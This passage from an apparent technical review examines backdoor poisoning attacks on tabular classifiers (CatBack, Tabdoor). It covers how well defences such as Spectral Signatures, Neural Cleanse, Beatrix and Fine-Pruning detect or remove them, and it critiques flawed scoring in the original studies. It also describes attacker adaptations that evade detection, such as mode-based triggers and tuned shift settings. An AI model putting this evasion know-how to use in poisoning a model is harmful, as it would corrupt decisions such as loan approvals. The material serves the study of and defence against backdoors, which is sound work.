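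CatBack might evade this check too. It searches for shifts that make a clean surrogate predict the target class. If those shifts also work on the lender's trusted model, that model will predict the planted labels and the check will flag few of the poisoned rows. If the model predicts other labels for most of them, the backdoor must depend on the poisoning, and the lender can use the mismatches to find the rows. A clean-label attack would largely evade the check because it changes no labels.

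## Whether the trained model gives the backdoor away

A lender who can't pick out the poisoned rows in a table can still look for traces of the backdoor in the trained model. The two main studies tested four defences, all designed for image classifiers. The defences work with activations, the numbers a network's neurons output for a given row.

| Defence | What the defender needs | What the defender does | When it should work |
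|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | The poisoned table and a network trained on it | Deletes training rows with unusual activations | Poisoned rows activate the network differently from genuine rows of the target class |
| Neural Cleanse | The model and some clean rows | Searches for a class that a small change can push any row into | Only the target class has such a shortcut, and there are enough other classes for comparison |
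| Beatrix | The model, some clean rows and inputs carrying the trigger | Flags inputs that activate unusual combinations of neurons | The trigger changes how neurons activate together |
| Fine-Pruning | The model and some clean rows | Removes neurons that clean rows hardly use, then retrains the rest | The backdoor depends on those neurons |

None of the four applies directly to XGBoost, which has no neurons or gradients. A lender could still train a neural network on the same table, use Spectral Signatures to delete suspicious rows, and train XGBoost on the rest.

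### Spectral Signatures

The defender takes all training rows with one label and records each row's activations $h_i$ in a late layer of the network. They then find the direction $v$ in which these activations vary most (in matrix terms, the top right singular vector). Each row's score depends on how far it lies from the mean $\bar{h}$ in that direction:

$$s_i = \left((h_i - \bar{h})^\top v\right)^2$$

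The defender deletes the rows with the highest scores and trains again.

This works if the poisoned rows cause most of the variation. If they make up a share $q$ of the rows with that label and lie a distance $D$ from the genuine ones, they add $q(1-q)D^2$ to the variance in the direction that separates the two groups. Suppose 200 of 4,000 "approve" rows are poisoned, and genuine approvals have a variance of 1 in that direction and 4 in another, perhaps one related to income. The direction separating the groups then has the largest variance only if $D$ is above about 8. With 40 poisoned rows, $D$ must be above 17. Tajalli and colleagues also found that lower poisoning rates are harder to detect.

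Pleiter and colleagues applied the method to the 64 activations that TabNet passes to its last layer. The poisoned rows mostly formed a group clearly separate from the genuine ones. The separation was weaker for the in-range trigger on Forest Cover Type, and the two groups overlapped on HIGGS. The HIGGS trigger mostly works on a clean model too, so poisoned rows probably activate the network much as genuine ones do.

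They then tested an attacker who knows about the defence. He overwrites the same three columns, but with the modes of the target class instead of the whole table. In the loan example, he would copy the most common values among approved applicants. The defence then mostly failed to separate the groups. On Forest Cover Type, the poisoned rows were still visible, but a class that the attacker hadn't targeted showed a similar pattern, so a defender might have deleted genuine rows from it.

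This evidence consists of histograms in which the researchers marked the poisoned rows. A lender would see the same histograms without the marks, and the paper doesn't report how many poisoned rows a given cutoff would remove. It also doesn't give an attack success rate for the adapted trigger, which could be weaker than the original.

To test CatBack, Tajalli and colleagues gave the detector the true poisoning rate and set it to flag 1.5 times that share of rows. In one place they report that the attack evaded detection in over 78% of cases, and in another that the defence failed in more than 75%. They don't list the cases or define evasion, so neither figure can be compared with Tabdoor's histograms. They attribute CatBack's evasion to its trigger being less obvious than Tabdoor's, but the adapted Tabdoor trigger, which is only three fixed values, mostly evaded detection too.

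The cutoff may have limited how many poisoned rows the detector could remove. The paper's description could mean that the detector deleted 3% of each class, or that it deleted a number of rows equal to 3% of the whole table from each class. At a poisoning rate of 2%, poisoned rows make up about 7.8% of the smaller class in Adult Census Income, because the attacker relabels rows from the whole table. Under the first reading, the detector could have removed at most 38% of the poisoned rows. Under the second, it would have deleted every training row for at least two of the seven cover types.

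### A stronger trigger is easier to detect

CatBack's setting $\mu$ is the share of rows outside the target class that the attacker uses to design the shifts, starting with the nearest. Suppose five rejected applicants need their approval scores raised by 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. With $\mu = 0.2$, the attacker designs the shifts for the first applicant only, and a rise of just over 0.5 points is enough. With $\mu = 1$, all five count, and the search favours a rise of up to 4 points.

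Because the attacker poisons rows at random, most poisoned rows still look like ordinary rejected applicants with the wrong label when the shift is small, so the model has little to learn from. Large shifts avoid this problem but change the activations more.

On Bank Marketing, a low $\mu$ weakened the attack, especially at low poisoning rates. Tajalli and colleagues suspect that this is because the table, the smallest of them, has few rows close to the boundary between the classes. With $\mu = 1$, a poisoning rate of 2% and class 1 as the target, Spectral Signatures could mostly find the poisoned rows. At a rate of 5% against FT-Transformer, lowering $\mu$ to 0.5 made it harder to remove all the poisoned rows. On Forest Cover Type, the same change made detection fail completely. The attack hardly needs a high $\mu$ there because nearly every trigger works.

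They describe $\mu = 1$ with a 2% poisoning rate as the least favourable setting for the attacker. But they also say that higher poisoning rates are easier to detect, and they ran attacks at rates of up to 10%. The evasion rate of over three quarters may therefore not be the attacker's worst case.

### How Neural Cleanse and Beatrix score a class

With Neural Cleanse, a lender who has only the finished model can search for the trigger itself. For each class, the search looks for the smallest change that moves clean rows from the other classes into it:

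$$\hat{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot u$$

Here $u$ holds replacement values, the mask $m$ has a number from 0 to 1 for each column, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A mask entry of 1 overwrites the column and an entry of 0 leaves it unchanged. The mask's size $L_t$ is the sum of its entries, so overwriting age, occupation and housing status gives a size of 3. If every other class needs a mask of size 8 or so, a size of 3 is suspicious.

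To decide what counts as suspicious, the defender computes a score for each class:

$$J_t = \frac{|L_t - \text{median}(L)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the classes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. A score above 2 counts as a detection.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) introduced Beatrix, which was designed for triggers that differ from input to input, as CatBack's poisoned values do. Beatrix uses Gram matrices, which contain the product of every pair of activations. Suppose genuine approvals activate two neurons as (2, 0) or (0, 2), equally often, and triggered rows activate them as (1, 1). The average is (1, 1) in both groups, so comparing averages can't distinguish them, but the product of the two activations is 0 for every genuine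 approval and 1 for every triggered row.

The defender first compares each input's products with those of clean examples from the predicted class and flags the input if they deviate too far. The cutoff can be set so that, for instance, 95% of clean inputs pass. The defender then measures how much the flagged inputs in each class differ from the rest and applies the same median-based formula to these measurements. A class is suspicious if its resulting score $J_t$ exceeds $e^2 \approx 7.39$, or equivalently if $\ln J_t > 2$.

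### With two classes, the score never changes

Suppose a loan model has only "approve" and "reject", with mask sizes $a$ and $b$, where $a < b$. Their median is $(a+b)/2$, and both classes lie $(b-a)/2$ from it. The MAD is therefore also $(b-a)/2$, and both classes score

$$J = \frac{(b-a)/2}{1.4826 \times (b-a)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} = 0.6745$$

The mask sizes cancel out of the score, which is 0.6745 for sizes of 3 and 8 and also for sizes of 0.01 and 1,000. The score therefore can't reach 2, however obvious the backdoor is. The same cancellation happens in Beatrix's second stage, where the logarithm is always $\ln 0.6745 = -0.3938$.

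Tajalli and colleagues tested these defences on five tables, four of which have two classes. The results below are for a 2% poisoning rate with class 1 as the target. "Discrepancy" is Beatrix's measure of the difference between inputs, before scaling.

| Table | Model | Neural Cleanse, backdoored | Neural Cleanse, clean | Beatrix discrepancy | Beatrix $\ln J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | FT-Transformer | 0.6745 | 0.6744 | 14.61 | −0.3938 |
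| | SAINT | 0.3699 | 0.6735 | 74.03 | −0.3938 |
| | TabNet | 0.6694 | 0.6731 | 43.09 | −0.3939 |
| Bank Marketing | FT-Transformer | 0.6745 | 0.6745 | 19.56 | −0.3938 |
| | SAINT | 0.6716 | 0.6730 | 28.08 | −0.3938 |
| | TabNet | 0.6735 | 0.6744 | 51.36 | −0.3938 |
| Credit Card Fraud | FT-Transformer | 0.6745 | 0.6744 | 32.11 | −0.3938 |
| | SAINT | 0.6744 | 0.6744 | 0.0001 | −9.2103 |
| | TabNet | 0.6644 | 0.6856 | 39.46 | −0.3938 |
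| HIGGS | FT-Transformer | 0.6745 | 0.6844 | 18.48 | −0.3938 |
| | SAINT | 0.6699 | 0.6838 | 24.27 | −0.3938 |
| | TabNet | 0.6740 | 0.6846 | 101.81 | −0.3938 |
| Forest Cover Type | FT-Transformer | 0.0033 | 0.0091 | 3.75 | −0.3938 |
| | SAINT | 1.5170 | 0.6742 | 13.22 | −0.0416 |
| | TabNet | 0.0046 | 1.9131 | 24.12 | 0.1113 |

On the two-class tables, 23 of the 24 Neural Cleanse scores are between 0.664 and 0.686, and 11 of the 12 Beatrix scores are −0.3938 or −0.3939. The discrepancy in those 11 cases ranges from 14.61 to 101.81 without affecting the score. An attack with an obvious trigger would have scored the same, so the two-class results can't show that CatBack evades either defence, although Tajalli and colleagues read the low scores as a complete failure of both to detect it.

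The recurring 0.67, which they explain as the standard deviation of a Laplace distribution, is the upper quartile of a standard normal distribution, and 1.4826 is its reciprocal.

The paper doesn't give the formula for its scores, and a few cells don't fit exactly. Programs often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and doing so here would produce scores slightly below 0.6745. The constant could also explain SAINT's 0.3699 on Adult Census Income if the two masks were almost equal in size. It can't explain the four clean models that scored above 0.6745, so those values are either misprints or come from another calculation. SAINT's −9.2103 on Credit Card Fraud is the logarithm of 0.0001, the same number as its discrepancy. The 0.0001 looks like a minimum value that the program substitutes for zero, in which case there was nothing for the test to compare.

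Forest Cover Type has seven classes, so its scores can vary. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored SAINT model a score of 1.5170, higher than the clean model's but still below the threshold of 2. For TabNet, the clean model scored 1.9131 and the backdoored one 0.0046, so lowering the threshold would have flagged the clean model first. The highest Beatrix value was 0.1113, also far below 2. These are real failures to detect CatBack, but they cover only one table and one target class, with a single result for each model.

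Beatrix's first stage would have been a valid test on all five tables, because it compares inputs with clean examples rather than comparing classes with one another. Tajalli and colleagues don't report how many triggered rows it flagged. They also give no Beatrix results for clean models, so it is unclear whether a discrepancy of 101.81 is unusual.

Pleiter and colleagues had already warned that Neural Cleanse fails with two classes. They pointed to a method made for that case.

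### A test that works with two classes

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) examines each class separately. The defender takes a clean row, finds the smallest change that flips its prediction, and applies that change to other rows of the same class. In a clean model, a change tailored to one row should seldom flip others, but in a backdoored model the smallest change may be the trigger, which flips nearly all of them.

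Their statistic, expected transferability, is the probability that a change found for one random row also flips another. If $P_M$ is the probability that two rows' changes flip each other and $P_N$ the probability that neither does, the remaining pairs transfer in one direction only. Half of those transfer from the first row to the second, so

$$\text{ET} = P_M + \frac{1 - P_M - P_N}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{P_M - P_N}{2}$$

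If 10% of pairs of rejected applicants transfer both ways and 70% neither way, the statistic is 0.2. If 80% transfer both ways and 5% neither way, it is 0.875. The defender reports a backdoor when the statistic exceeds 0.5, and uses this threshold for every dataset.

Xiang and colleagues' method detected 239 of 250 attacks on six image datasets, with 20 clean images per class. They ran one search for triggers added to the image and another for triggers that replace part of it. On 145 clean classifiers, the first search raised no false alarms and the second raised 14.

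The first method searches for the kind of trigger CatBack uses, so it is a more suitable test for CatBack than Neural Cleanse. Tajalli and colleagues don't include it among their defences.

The test may still raise false alarms on tables. In a linear model, the smallest change that flips a prediction points in the same direction for every row, so a change that flips a row far from the decision boundary also flips all the closer ones. For almost every pair of rows, the change therefore transfers only one way, and a clean model scores about one half, which is the threshold. Categorical columns could push the score higher. If switching from "rents" to "owns" is the smallest valid change for many rejected applicants, it transfers both ways between them. Xiang and colleagues assume continuous data for part of their theory, so that part does not cover categorical changes like this one.

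### Columns that act like triggers in a clean model

Pleiter and colleagues found a similar problem when they searched for triggers by brute force. They set one column to each possible value in turn, including some outside its normal range, and recorded how the model classified the test rows.

At high elevations in the Forest Cover Type dataset, a clean model consistently predicted class 6, while the backdoored model predicted class 4, the attacker's target. But the backdoored model also predicted class 5 for every row when elevation was set near 500, which is lower than any plot in the table. A defender who didn't know the target class would have found two apparent triggers, one of them false. When the attacker instead used slope, a less important column, there were no false triggers and the real one was easy to identify.

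Triggers in two columns were harder to find, because changing only one of the columns didn't fully activate the backdoor. In LOAN, setting the loan's sub-grade to one particular value made a clean model put more than 90% of rows in a single class. A search for the smallest trigger would probably find that column before the attacker's two columns.

Image models have natural shortcuts too. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that strong natural features of other classes can produce detection scores as high as the target class's. It proposes suppressing each class's natural features during the search. An ordinary class's score should then drop sharply, while the target class's score keeps the part that comes from the trigger. On a table, this would mean discounting the normal effect of elevation before looking for a backdoor.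 That could fail if the attacker's trigger also uses elevation, as Tabdoor's does.

### Fine-Pruning

Fine-Pruning tries to remove a backdoor without first checking whether the model has one. The defender runs clean rows through the network, removes the neurons with the lowest activations, and trains the remaining network on clean data.

Pleiter and colleagues tested pruning on an FT-Transformer trained on Forest Cover Type, with a trigger in one column. They pruned only the feed-forward layers, which process each column's vector separately after the attention layers have combined information across columns. They left the attention layers intact because a one-column trigger shouldn't need them, and because pruning them as well doubled the loss of clean accuracy.

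| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| After pruning | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After further training | 92.1% | 4.2% |

The researchers had to prune half of the neurons before the trigger stopped working. Clean accuracy fell from the start, but the attack success rate began to fall only after about 20% were gone, so clean rows and the backdoor probably share neurons. Because the researchers knew the trigger, they could tell when to stop pruning, but a lender who didn't know it would have to guess.

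Tajalli and colleagues removed up to 90% of the feed-forward neurons from FT-Transformer and SAINT, then trained the models for five more epochs (passes through the data). The results below are percentages before and after the defence, at a pruning rate of 90%.

| Table (share of target class) | Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income (24%) | FT-Transformer | 86.35 → 85.28 | 99.62 → 25.43 |
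| | SAINT | 85.74 → 87.90 | 93.38 → 84.34 |
| Bank Marketing (47%) | FT-Transformer | 86.43 → 80.92 | 99.91 → 23.29 |
| | SAINT | 85.85 → 86.94 | 100.0 → 99.96 |
| Forest Cover Type (49%) | FT-Transformer | 96.28 → 79.34 | 100.0 → 98.74 |
| | SAINT | 96.73 → 90.55 | 99.97 → 65.50 |
| Credit Card Fraud (0.2%) | FT-Transformer | 99.95 → 99.95 | 99.98 → 0.15 |
| | SAINT | 99.94 → 99.95 | 99.87 → 91.49 |
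| HIGGS (53%) | FT-Transformer | 83.96 → 77.24 | 100.0 → 63.99 |
| | SAINT | 80.64 → 78.89 | 99.95 → 77.67 |

They state that the defence failed in more than 75% of results. Counting two further tests on Poker Hand, the defence clearly removed the backdoor in 3 of 12 cases, a failure rate of exactly 75%. Some of the failures are partial. If the HIGGS test included rows already in the target class, FT-Transformer's 63.99% means the trigger still moved about a quarter of the other rows into that class.

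FT-Transformer's results also help show whether CatBack's shifts work without poisoning. After pruning, the model was still 85% accurate on Adult Census Income, but triggered rows reached the target class about as often as they would if the model ignored the trigger. On Bank Marketing, they reached it less often than that. The shifts alone evidently couldn't move most rows into the target class in these models, so much of the attack's success must have come from the poisoning. A pruned model is only a rough substitute for an unpoisoned one, but these results are some of the best available evidence that CatBack plants a real backdoor.

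Tajalli and colleagues suggest that Fine-Pruning fails on large or complicated tables because the task uses more neurons. This explanation fits the results for FT-Transformer but not for SAINT, whose backdoor survived almost intact on Bank Marketing, the smallest table. SAINT's 87.90% clean accuracy on Adult Census Income is also odd, because it is about 1.5 points above the best unpoisoned model in their encoding comparison. Tajalli and colleagues don't state which rows they used for the extra training.

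### Why the two Cover Type results differ

The same defence on the same model and table cut Tabdoor's success rate to 4.2% but left CatBack's at 98.74%. Several differences could explain the gap:

- Tabdoor's trigger was an extreme value in one column, whereas CatBack can shift all 54. A pattern across columns may depend on the attention layers, which neither team pruned in these tests.
- Pleiter and colleagues stopped pruning when the backdoor was gone and then trained until the model stopped improving, using 20,000 clean rows (a fifth of them for validation). Tajalli and colleagues removed nearly all the feed-forward neurons and stopped training after five epochs.
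- Tabdoor's target was a rare cover type. CatBack's was the most common one, and a damaged model is more likely to fall back on a common class.

CatBack's clean accuracy of 79%, against Tabdoor's 92%, suggests that the pruned network hadn't recovered. Further training might have restored its accuracy with or without weakening the backdoor. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that CatBack's trigger is harder to remove. Testing that would require running both triggers with the same target class, pruning rate and amount of retraining, and applying each trigger to an unpoisoned model pruned in the same way.

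### Using the categories to search for a trigger

Both teams call for defences designed for tables. Tajalli and colleagues suggest detectors that don't depend on how the user preprocesses the data, and robustness guarantees that cover mixed columns.

Categorical columns have few enough values for a defender to try them all, an advantage that images don't offer. A table like Adult Census Income has about 100 categories across its categorical columns, which makes fewer than 5,000 pairs. A lender could write each pair into 1,000 clean rows and run the suspect model on them, which would take under 5 million predictions. Natural shortcuts can also change predictions, so the lender could repeat the search on a model trained on older, trusted data and investigate only the pairs that affect the two models differently.

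This search would probably find a fixed trigger made of two categories, such as "clerk" and "with relatives". It would work less well if the backdoor also required age 41. To detect CatBack, the lender would have to search for shifts instead of fixed values, and numerical columns have no complete list of shifts to try.
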